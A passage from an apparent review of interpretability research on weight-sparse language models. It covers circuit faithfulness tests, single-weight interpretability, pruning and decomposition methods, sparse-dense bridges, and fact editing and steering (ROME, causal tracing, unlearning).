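Suppose node A adds 2 to the score of the right answer, node B adds 5 and node C subtracts 5. The total is 2, and any positive score gives the right answer. If a circuit keeps only A, its score is also 2, so B and C look irrelevant. The other combinations show that they are not:

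| Nodes removed | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| C only | 7 |
| B only | −3 |

Stochastic ablation removes random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If B and C each have a 50 per cent chance of removal, one draw in four gives the wrong answer. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. The commenter recommends using the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because a subset optimised for a single prompt could exploit noise in that prompt and break even a faithful circuit.

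Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) show in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* how much the choice of test can matter. They split the weight matrices of a small dense language model into about 10,000 active parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. They then looked for the parts needed to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586.

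A search without random or adversarial ablation found six parts. Some carried information that "princess" is female to the position where the pronoun comes next, and others detected "lost" and made an object pronoun more likely. A search that included both kinds of ablation kept 150 parts. The table gives the probability of "her" under each test:

| Parts kept | Ordinary masking | Random masking | Adversarial masking |
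|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts gave a simple, readable explanation and still predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". They also passed the random test, so only adversarial ablation exposed the problem. Braun and colleagues explain that these parts raise the score for "her" but don't suppress other words that the rest of the model might predict.

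Even without adversarial masking, the circuit was much more confident than the full model, which was a warning sign. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and an explanation should account for that uncertainty as well as the preferred answer. The 150-part version was also too confident under ordinary masking, and adversarial masking lowered its probability below the full model's, so it was still incomplete.

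The researchers say in their announcement of this work that their result casts some doubt on most methods for finding subnetworks. This is plausible because many of these methods also search for a small set of units that performs well. But the princess example comes from a dense model and a single prompt, and its units are parts of weight matrices, not neurons. It doesn't show how a sparse model's circuits would perform under the same test.

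Adversarial ablation also has no natural limit on how strong the adversary should be. Braun and colleagues measured how far their decomposition's predictions moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers do not think perfect resistance is necessarily desirable, so someone has to choose a limit.

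Drori proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. If circuits in both kinds of model grew by the same factor, the sparse models would keep their advantage. If pruning had artificially helped the sparse circuits more than the dense ones, much of that advantage could disappear.

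Drori also wants similar tests for attribution graphs, which trace a model's prediction back through the features that contributed to it. These graphs might be more faithful because the procedure for simplifying them doesn't directly minimise task loss. However, cross-layer transcoders, the networks that researchers use to find features for such graphs, can introduce another kind of error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, so the explanation gave the right output but described the wrong steps.

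### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim remove one weight at a time instead of searching for a circuit. There is therefore no large set of removed nodes whose effects could cancel.

A language model's rule for when a weight matters has to pass two tests, which the researchers combine into one score,

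min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

where recovery is the share of the damage they undo by restoring the weight where the rule holds, and the inverse is the share they undo by restoring it everywhere else. The pass mark is 0.75.

A random rule that holds for 40 per cent of tokens should recover about 40 per cent of the damage and leave about 60 per cent for the other tokens, which gives a score of 0.4. Because the method rejects any rule that holds for more than half of all tokens, random rules should score no more than about 0.5. But the researchers choose the best of 100 candidates for each weight, and one of these may fit the text used to choose it by luck. They therefore report three pass rates:

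| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Robust, ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A rule counts towards the robust rate only if its average score across ten new samples is high enough to pass and clearly distinguishable from that of an uninterpretable weight. The robust rate is the most cautious measure. In the Python model, about one in three weights passes on a single new sample, but the robust rate is less than one in six.

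Summaries of the research give different figures for the share of weights that have a short description. The July abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for a sparse model, which does not match any column in the table. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version presented at ICML 2026, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. Those figures match the results on one new sample, which is not enough evidence to treat them as robust rates.

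Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the gap between sparse and dense models widens under stricter testing. For the two short-story models, the ratio rises from 1.6 on the original text to 6.4 under the robust measure, but the difference is about 8 percentage points in every column. Stricter testing removes a similar number of weights from both models, which eliminates nearly all the apparent successes in the dense one.

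The sparse models' scores were also more stable. The researchers estimated that about 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights would remain if they changed the text sample, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia-70M. A high score in Pythia was therefore much more likely to reflect the particular sample.

The method also independently checks the string-closing circuit. One weight in that circuit matters when the model must avoid closing a string too early. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 on this weight, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Adding up to eight earlier tokens to the rule raised the score to 0.83. This suggests the weight helps track strings in ordinary code while the rest of the model is running, which the pruned circuit could not show.

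In Drori's sparse short-story model, the method revealed more about a neuron that fired on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". The neuron had 86 inputs with nonzero weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six responded to speech verbs and increased the neuron's activation. Three responded mainly to words such as "thought" and "believed" and reduced its activation, which helped the neuron distinguish speech from thought. Others responded to punctuation or particular words.

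Testing weights separately avoids producing a circuit that is just an artifact of many simultaneous changes, but it can miss what the weights do together. If two weights do the same job, the model may work almost normally when only one is removed, so both can seem unimportant even though removing both would cause serious damage.

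## Can a dense model that is already trained be made sparse and readable?

Most language models are dense, and training a sparse replacement for each would take a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore tried to get some of the benefits of sparsity from existing models. They often call this pruning, but the word covers different aims. Engineers prune a model to make it smaller while keeping all its abilities, whereas an interpretability researcher may want only the part that does one task, such as closing quoted strings, even if the rest stops working. Other researchers preserve the model's full behavior but rewrite its weight matrices as combinations of sparser pieces.

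### Pruning to save memory

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the size of the inputs that those weights multiply. Wanda, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, takes this into account with the score

|w| × ‖x‖,

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of values its input takes on some sample text. For each neuron, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a neuron has three inputs and must lose one:

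| Input | Weight | Typical input size | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| B | −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Magnitude pruning removes B's weight, which typically changes the neuron's total input by 0.4, compared with only 0.06 when Wanda removes A's.

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh introduced in 2023, also adjusts other weights to make up for the ones it removes. It scores each weight by dividing its square by the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹, where the matrix H measures how the inputs vary together. This score estimates the error that would remain after the adjustment. In the example, suppose B's input is always exactly twice C's. Together they contribute −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 times C's input, so SparseGPT could remove B's weight and change C's to −0.1 without affecting the neuron.

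According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such methods can make a dense model substantially sparser with little or no retraining. But a common target is to remove about half the weights, which would still leave a neuron that reads from 1,000 channels with about 500 connections to explain. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, by comparison, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

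Compression methods also do not optimize for interpretable neurons. They aim to preserve each layer's output, so if they succeed, a polysemantic neuron should stay polysemantic. Pruning might still make neurons clearer by removing weak connections that carry only interference, but compression is usually evaluated by perplexity and accuracy, which would not show whether it did. A direct test would run AutoInterp, or a search for circuits, on the same model before and after compression.

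### Finding the part that does one task

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used pruning to find out what BERT, an early transformer, had learned about language. They froze BERT's weights and searched for a subset that could do a language task, with a simple trained output layer on top. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, for this purpose, but the probe may learn the task by itself.

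In their method, a mask between 0 and 1 multiplies each weight, or each group of weights such as a neuron. To calculate a mask, they draw a random number S between 0 and 1, from a distribution that training can shift up or down, and compute

mask = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1)).

Any S below about 0.08 gives a mask of exactly 0, and any S above about 0.92 gives exactly 1. Gradient descent can still adjust the masks smoothly, although many end up fully on or off. The objective is the task loss plus a penalty on the expected share of nonzero masks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same procedure. Gao and colleagues tried a similar one on their sparse models but could not improve on their on/off switches.

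Cao and colleagues also ran the search on a copy of BERT with random weights, to see how well it could do when the model had learned nothing. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Trained BERT, subnetwork | Trained BERT, classifier | Random weights, subnetwork | Random weights, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical structure | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
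| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The subnetworks did better than the classifiers on the trained model in all three tasks. On random weights they did much worse at recognising names, which suggests that the search mostly found something BERT had learned. The evidence is weaker for parts of speech, where the subnetworks reached 71.5 per cent on random weights, slightly better than the classifier.

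The subnetworks also show roughly where BERT does each task. The subnetworks for parts of speech were in the earliest layers, followed by those for grammatical structure and then names. When the layers had random weights, the subnetworks were spread evenly across them. These locations reveal little about how BERT does the tasks, and Gao and colleagues consider circuits of this kind too large to interpret directly.

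*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) removes connections instead of weights or neurons. Each connection runs from the output of an attention head or MLP layer to the input of a later one. The residual stream normally adds all the earlier outputs together, so the method stores them separately to let each later head or layer receive a different selection.

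Bhaskar and colleagues cut a connection by activation patching, using a paired prompt with a different answer. During training, a connection can be partly cut:

z × (original signal) + (1 − z) × (signal from the paired prompt).

If the two signals are 3 and 1 and z is 0.25, the connection passes on 1.5. Training adjusts every z to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while removing a target share of the connections. Matching the full model's predictions is stricter than requiring a low task loss, because a circuit that is much more confident than the full model also scores badly.

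In one test, GPT-2 had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. Edge pruning removed 98.8 per cent of the connections and matched the full model as closely as an earlier method that removed 96.8 per cent. It also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers built from known programs, though such transformers are likely to be much tidier than a trained language model.

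The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, which had to work out whether expressions such as "(not False) and True" are true. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for one circuit when the prompt gave instructions and another when it gave worked examples:

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
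| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Shared by both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit keeps fewer than 1 in 2,500 connections and is nearly as accurate as the full model on its own kind of prompt. The connections that the circuits share are also fairly accurate, so the model probably uses some of the same mechanisms for both kinds of prompt. Despite this similar accuracy, each circuit disagreed with the full model on about one answer in ten.

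These circuits are still hard to read, because a thousand connections is a lot to explain and each one carries a vector of several thousand numbers between parts of the model that may do many things. By comparison, each of the nine connections in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit is a single weight. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit. In that region, one attention head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a later head attends from the next value back to that operator. They suspect that these two heads compute the value of the expression, but have not confirmed it.

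The choice of circuit also depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the search on GPT-2 with 12 random seeds, two circuits usually shared 50 to 70 per cent of their combined connections. In a separate check, they removed connections one at a time and found that those that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, but some mattered only to the circuit. The researchers therefore recommend testing any explanation on the full model, which would also catch some of the problems that Drori found in sparse models.

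### Making only the last layer sparse

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, had the narrower aim of helping people find a model's mistakes. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the final activations for each class. Wong and colleagues left the earlier layers alone and replaced this layer with one that minimises

prediction error + λ × (α × sum of |w| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of w²).

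The elastic net combines an L1 penalty with a squared penalty, and the squared penalty makes the choice between very similar activations less arbitrary.

Making the layer sparse reduced accuracy only slightly. An image classifier needed only about 20 activations per class instead of 2,048. The accuracy of a version of BERT that detects toxic comments fell from 83.3 to 82.5 per cent. When the researchers kept only the five activations with the largest weights, the sparse layer still reached 82.3 per cent, but the dense layer fell to 55.4 per cent, not far above guessing. Someone who read only the dense layer's largest weights would therefore learn little about how it makes decisions.

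Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict an image classifier's output. Annotators saw pictures of five activations that the last layer used for an unnamed class, then chose which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the dense one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. This test measures human understanding more directly than circuit size does, but it did not cover language models. Also, five activations are a larger share of what a sparse layer uses, which may explain much of the difference.

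With language models, the sparse layer helped reveal a bias. Earlier researchers had found that a toxicity classifier treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and had trained a new version to correct this. Wong and colleagues gave the new version a sparse last layer and looked at the words that most activated its inputs. Identity words now appeared as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed the label to non-toxic.

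The test used the version with the sparse layer, so it does not show how strong the bias was in the original. The activations below the last layer still come from a dense network and can be polysemantic. Even so, the example shows that making just one layer sparse can make a model easier to debug.

### Rewriting the weights in sparser pieces

Yan and colleagues adapted a compression method that replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This creates a new set of units between the inputs and outputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of some inputs, using weights from one column of A, and writes the result to some outputs, using weights from one row of B. Suppose four inputs each affect the same four outputs with a weight of 1. W has 16 nonzero entries, but a single unit that adds up the inputs and passes the total to each output needs only 8 connections.

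The method limits the total number of nonzero entries in A and B and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²,

where h is a vector of input activations recorded on sample text. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no text and simply makes AB as close to W as possible. When A and B had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, this version had a smaller relative error in the weights (0.37 compared with 0.42), but the version fitted to text gave better predictions. The reason is the same as for Wanda: an error in a weight does little harm if its input is usually small.

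The researchers first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They ranked the new units by their effect on a task and mean-ablated all but the highest-ranked. At equal loss, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than circuits built from transcoders. These circuits also needed fewer connections than circuits from two exact but dense factorisations of W, so factorising alone does not explain the result. However, counting connections puts dense units at a disadvantage, as it did in Gao and colleagues' comparison.

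They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once. The combined errors raised the loss to 3.90, but further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 21 million tokens of text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2, while the new model used 2.9 billion. The new model was trained on less than a tenth as much text as Gao and colleagues had in their dataset, which may be why removing its circuits barely affected two of the four tasks. The comparison shows that an existing model can be converted with little further training, but not that conversion gives clearer circuits than sparse training does at its best.

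The converted GPT-2 has about a third as many nonzero weights as the original, so it is much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues had about 767 units for each of GPT-2's MLP output matrices, which have 2.4 million entries each. If A and B together have a third that many nonzero weights, each unit has about 1,000 connections on average.

The evidence that people can understand these units is limited. The researchers examined six highly ranked units for a task in which GPT-2 must complete a range of years with a later year. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to syntax and one to named entities. These labels were based on each unit's 20 strongest activations in a sample of only 2,048 tokens, so, like the test of SoLU neurons, they could miss other meanings.

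Yan and colleagues also used one unit to make a small edit to GPT-2's original weights. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 and hardly changed the predictions on seven unrelated prompts. It had fewer side effects than an edit based on a random unit, but an edit based directly on the model's activation for that prompt did better, so the unit was not necessary for a precise edit.

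Parameter decomposition, the method behind the "princess" example, also splits weight matrices into units, but each unit can read from and write to every channel. It favours decompositions in which only a few units matter on any one input. Yan and colleagues found that the original version did not reproduce GPT-2's predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they compared their own method with a modified version.

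Neither approach guarantees that its units are the ones the model actually uses. Many pairs of sparse matrices can approximate the same W. Yan and colleagues also warn that the units they find may depend on the sample text, the starting values and the number of connections allowed.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues left the dense model unchanged and trained a weight-sparse model alongside it. They connected the two with bridges, which translate between the models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge's encoder multiplies the dense activations by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, and its decoder uses another matrix to translate back. The bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

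Besides the usual pretraining loss, training minimises three others:

- The translation loss is the squared error between each model's activations and the bridge's translation from the other model, relative to the size of the activations.
- The dense-to-sparse loss covers runs that start in the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse model. It measures how far the final predictions are from those of the dense model.
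- The sparse-to-dense loss does the same for runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one.

The translation loss alone would not be enough, because even a small error could remove something that later layers depend on. A four-layer model has four attention and four MLP sublayers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign them to the dense or the sparse model. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues trained only on runs that switch models once.

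A bridge lets someone use a channel in the sparse model to steer the dense one. Suppose a sparse channel is 1 inside a double-quoted string and −1 inside a single-quoted one. Switching it from double to single changes its value by −2. If the decoder maps that channel to two dense channels with weights of 0.3 and −0.1, those channels shift by −0.6 and 0.2. The researchers also correct for the different scales of the two models, then multiply the shifts by a steering strength between 0 and 1.

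They tried this on a four-layer dense model with a channel much like the one in the example. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, but as they increased the steering strength, the dense model's probability of closing it with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The second demonstration used another sparse model connected to the same dense one. In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it, but `return True` does not. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and steered it as though the line had begun with `while`. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than for quotation marks. They describe the steering as partly editing the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

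These are two examples in one small model, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. The results are good evidence that the channels correspond to directions that affect the dense model's output, but they don't show that the dense model computes those directions with the same circuit as the sparse one. One could also steer the dense model without a sparse model, by using the difference between its activations on two prompts. The advantage of a bridge is that the direction comes from a channel whose connections someone can trace.

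Gao and colleagues have some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. The two kinds of model tend to have high losses on the same tokens, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained with different random seeds. But some tokens are hard to predict by any method, so the correlation is only weak evidence that the models have similar circuits.

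Since a sparse counterpart for a whole frontier model would be impractical, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases where a model deceives someone or refuses a request.

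## Are sparse models easier to edit?

Steering a model through bridges, as Gao and colleagues did, changes it only temporarily, whereas an edit to its weights lasts. The distinction isn't always sharp, since adding the same number to a unit's activation on every token has the same effect as changing one learned constant. Both steering and editing require checking for unintended changes.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score an edit on whether it works, whether it carries over to paraphrases, and whether it leaves similar facts alone. Let p be the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. The first two scores use the formula

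(p′ − p)/(1 − p),

which is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved. The third score is

1 − |p′ − p|/(0.5 + |p − 0.5|),

which is 1 if the probability did not move and 0 if it moved as far as it could. Suppose someone edits a model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. With made-up probabilities for "Paris", the scores would be:

| Test | Prompt | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
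| It works | The Space Needle is located in | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It carries over | The Space Needle is situated in | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| It leaves other facts alone | Pike Place Market is located in | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

A good edit should also change the facts that follow from it. For example, the edited model should now name France as the Space Needle's country, but none of these scores would measure that.

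### Fewer shared parts

An edit has side effects when the weights it changes also affect other behaviours. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, made a dense copy of a sparse layer. Removing one sparse neuron's role from the dense copy could mean altering about 20 neurons that all have other roles too, whereas in the sparse layer someone could just delete that one neuron.

The string-closing circuit illustrates both the advantage and its limits. Its two neurons and two attention channels use only 9 of their 41 connections for this task, so editing them could affect other behaviours through the remaining 32. Deleting a neuron also removes the connections the circuit doesn't use. Changing a weight that feeds into a neuron alters its activation, and that change passes through all its outgoing connections.

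It might be safer to change a weight near the end of the circuit, such as the one the attention head uses to write to channel 83, but any other part of the model that reads channel 83 would still receive a different value. The figure of 41 leaves out those other parts because it counts only the connections of the neurons and attention channels.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, one input weight to the neuron that detects double quotation marks seemed to matter in JSON, a data format, and another in docstrings, the quoted descriptions that programmers put in their code. An edit intended for `print("hello")` could therefore affect how the model writes documentation. But a person could check all 32 unused connections before making the edit. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the two neurons alone would have more than 8,000 connections.

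Sparsity could also make a mistaken edit more harmful. In the same study, the sparse models had a sizeable group of weights that each changed the loss by at least 0.0001 when removed, while the dense models had hardly any. Changing one weight at random would therefore usually affect a dense model less.

### Why edits to a dense layer spill over

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a well-known method for editing single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They used a procedure called causal tracing. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the model likely to lose the answer. They then restored internal activations from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought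 the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such MLP layer as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key k that identifies the subject, and the matrix W turns this key into a value Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To insert a new fact, Meng and colleagues average the activations over several texts that end with the subject's name, which gives the key k\*. They then use gradient descent to find a value v\* that produces the new answer without much changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they replace W with

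Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where the matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia. The new matrix turns k\* into exactly v\*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction on the right is the share of the edit that spills over onto k. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the edited key is (1, 1, 0, 0). If C is the identity matrix, the key (0, 1, 1, 0), which shares one neuron with the edited key, receives half the edit, while (0, 0, 1, 1), which shares none, receives none. If the shared neuron is much more active on ordinary text, so that its entry in C is 4 instead of 1, the spillover falls from a half to a fifth because ROME puts more of the change on the less active neuron.

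This can't always remove the spillover. If k\* is a weighted sum of other keys, no change to W can alter its value without altering the value of at least one of the others. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 linearly independent keys, so if it stores more facts than that, some of them can't be edited separately.

Sparse activations make two tokens less likely to share active neurons. If 8 of 8,192 neurons fire on each token, as in the Sparse Transformer, and they fire independently, two tokens share fewer than 0.01 active neurons on average. If half of 1,024 neurons fire, the average is 256. But an edit needs some shared neurons to carry over to paraphrases. The ideal neuron would fire for every way of expressing a fact and for nothing else. If a neuron fires rarely because it responds to only one spelling, an edit to it would stay local but would not generalise.

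On 10,000 question-answering records, ROME made the new answer the model's top prediction 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the layer on the new fact, did so 99.6 per cent of the time, so this test hardly distinguishes the two methods. To look for side effects, Meng and colleagues checked one unrelated fact per record. The unedited model answered only 24.2 per cent of these correctly, so there were few correct answers for an edit to damage. They also built CounterFact, a harder set of false statements, and report that ROME achieved both generalisation and specificity on it, while other methods sacrificed one or the other.

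### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit partly by using causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tested whether this is a good way to choose. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly, and then edited each fact at several layers. If it is best to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers where tracing finds a strong effect.

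They found no such pattern. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score on the first test was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they report the same result with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also tried versions of the task closer to causal tracing. In the closest one, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing then had some relation to success, but the choice of layer still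 predicted success much better.

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a layer that played little part in recalling "Seattle" can still add a signal for "Paris" that is strong enough to override "Seattle".

The result may not fully apply to models trained to be sparse. Hase and colleagues located facts only to groups of five neighbouring MLP layers, whereas researchers can trace a sparse circuit to single weights. ROME can change every entry in a matrix, so it would fill in many of the zeros. An edit that keeps the model sparse can change only the existing nonzero weights, so a neuron with four output weights can still write to only four channels. The location of such an edit should matter more, although someone could still override a behaviour in a later layer without changing its circuit.

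Some evidence already suggests that finding a sparse circuit isn't always enough to edit a model. Removing the circuit barely affected the weight-sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained on two of the tasks, so an editor who relied on the circuit for those tasks would have changed the wrong part of the model. Better-trained sparse models may behave differently.

### Steering through a few units

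It is possible to control a behaviour through a few units even in an ordinary network. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, studied a dense LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. They replaced its activations h with

(1 − m)h + mb,

where m is a mask of zeros and ones and b contains replacement values. Training adjusted both to make the model prefer the word it had ranked lower, such as a plural verb instead of a singular one, while a limit on the L0 norm of m kept the number of altered units small.

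Changing five units at the subject of the sentence reversed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs 88.8 per cent of the time. Changing about six units reversed its choice between "he" and "she" in 95.8 per cent of sentences about people's jobs. When the researchers made the same change at every token, changing about three units reversed either choice almost every time. One of these units had to be set to −1 to get a singular verb and to about 0.5 to get a plural one.

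De Cao and colleagues concluded that these units had no other discernible role. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the interventions worked. They used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed at every position in the sentence, but the sentences came from a small set of templates, and side effects on ordinary text could be quite different. In the version that changed every token, adding a penalty for disturbing other predictions reduced the divergence on the verb task from 0.208 to 0.075, with almost no loss of accuracy. The interventions found without the penalty had therefore disturbed other predictions more than necessary.

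Takahashi and colleagues steered their TopK models by changing single residual channels. They chose channels with a narrow range of strong tokens, labelled them by hand, and added a constant between 5 and 30 to one of them at every token. After "Once upon a time," the model normally began a story about two brothers. With a "science" channel increased, it wrote a readable passage about scientists. With a "work" channel increased, it wrote about a power plant and soon started repeating itself. With a "number" channel increased, it produced mostly strings of number words such as "fourteen" and "five".

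These examples show that the channels affect what the model writes, but the edit in the "number" example also changed other behaviour. TopK itself causes one side effect, because only 64 channels can be active and forcing one on may push another out. The researchers give no success rate and did not steer a dense model for comparison.

During training, the "work" channel first responded selectively to the word "work" in the lower layers, and later did so in nearly all layers. Someone who wanted to remove the concept permanently might therefore have to change weights throughout the model, but they would know which channel to look for.

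Korznikov and colleagues gave the Sparse Transformer the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" and multiplied the activation of its hunger neuron by −5. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of "spin", "point" and "wonder" rose. The model still predicted a verb, which suggests that the change did not disrupt the grammar of this sentence. The researchers didn't measure how the change affected other text.

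This setting subtracts five times the neuron's usual contribution, which no ordinary input could do because the neuron's ReLU never produces a negative activation. Setting the neuron to zero would better indicate what a lasting edit could do, because deleting its output weights would have the same effect. But such an edit might be too weak, since the model kept about a fifth of its original probability for "eat" even when the researchers set all 11 neurons in the circuit to zero.

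### Removing unwanted cues and abilities

A more practical goal is to stop a model from relying on something it should ignore. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024) did this with sparse autoencoders. A person looked through the features a classifier used and switched off those irrelevant to its task, such as features related to gender in a classifier of professions. The underlying language model was dense, so the result supports editing a model through a sparse description of it, but isn't evidence that training a sparse model makes editing easier. Gao and colleagues note that circuits built from these features can have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, too many for a person to check individually.

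*SWEET* (2026) makes a similar kind of change permanent. It selects neurons and attention heads in a language model and removes one direction d from their output weights:

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W,

where d has length 1 and represents the unwanted cue. If a neuron writes (3, 4) to two channels and d is (1, 0), the edited neuron writes (0, 4). It can no longer contribute to the cue, but it keeps the rest of its output. This is gentler than deleting the neuron and could suit polysemantic ones, provided that d does not also carry information the model needs. The method chooses how many units to edit by averaging accuracy on the original problems and on altered versions of them. An edit therefore gains nothing by making the model equally bad at both.

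The goal of unlearning is to remove a whole ability. Selective pruning does this by deleting the units that matter most for the unwanted ability relative to everything else. Suppose deleting neuron A raises the loss by 0.4 on the unwanted task and 0.01 on other text, while deleting neuron B raises it by 0.6 and 0.3. A is the better one to delete, even though B affects the task more, because deleting A raises the loss 40 times as much on the task as on other text, compared with only twice as much for B.

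Pruning weights can remove an ability from a model without sparse training if the ability is already fairly separate from the others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues (2026) that harmful generation in dense language models depends on a compact set of weights that can be pruned. The open question is whether more abilities are separable in this way in sparse models, and whether removing them does less damage.

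### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have compared the side effects of the same targeted weight edits in a sparse model and a dense model of equal loss. The nearest evidence for language models comes from deleting single weights. In Gao and colleagues' Python model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted a weight that mattered when the current token was `import` or `from`. On average, the deletion's effect was almost entirely limited to those tokens, since restoring the weight only there undid essentially all of the increase in loss and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

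Such clean cases were more common in sparse models than in dense ones, but they show only that a deletion can make predictions worse in a known place, not that an edit can replace one behaviour with another. The comparison may also be uneven, because the closest sparse and dense pair had the same architecture but not necessarily the same loss.

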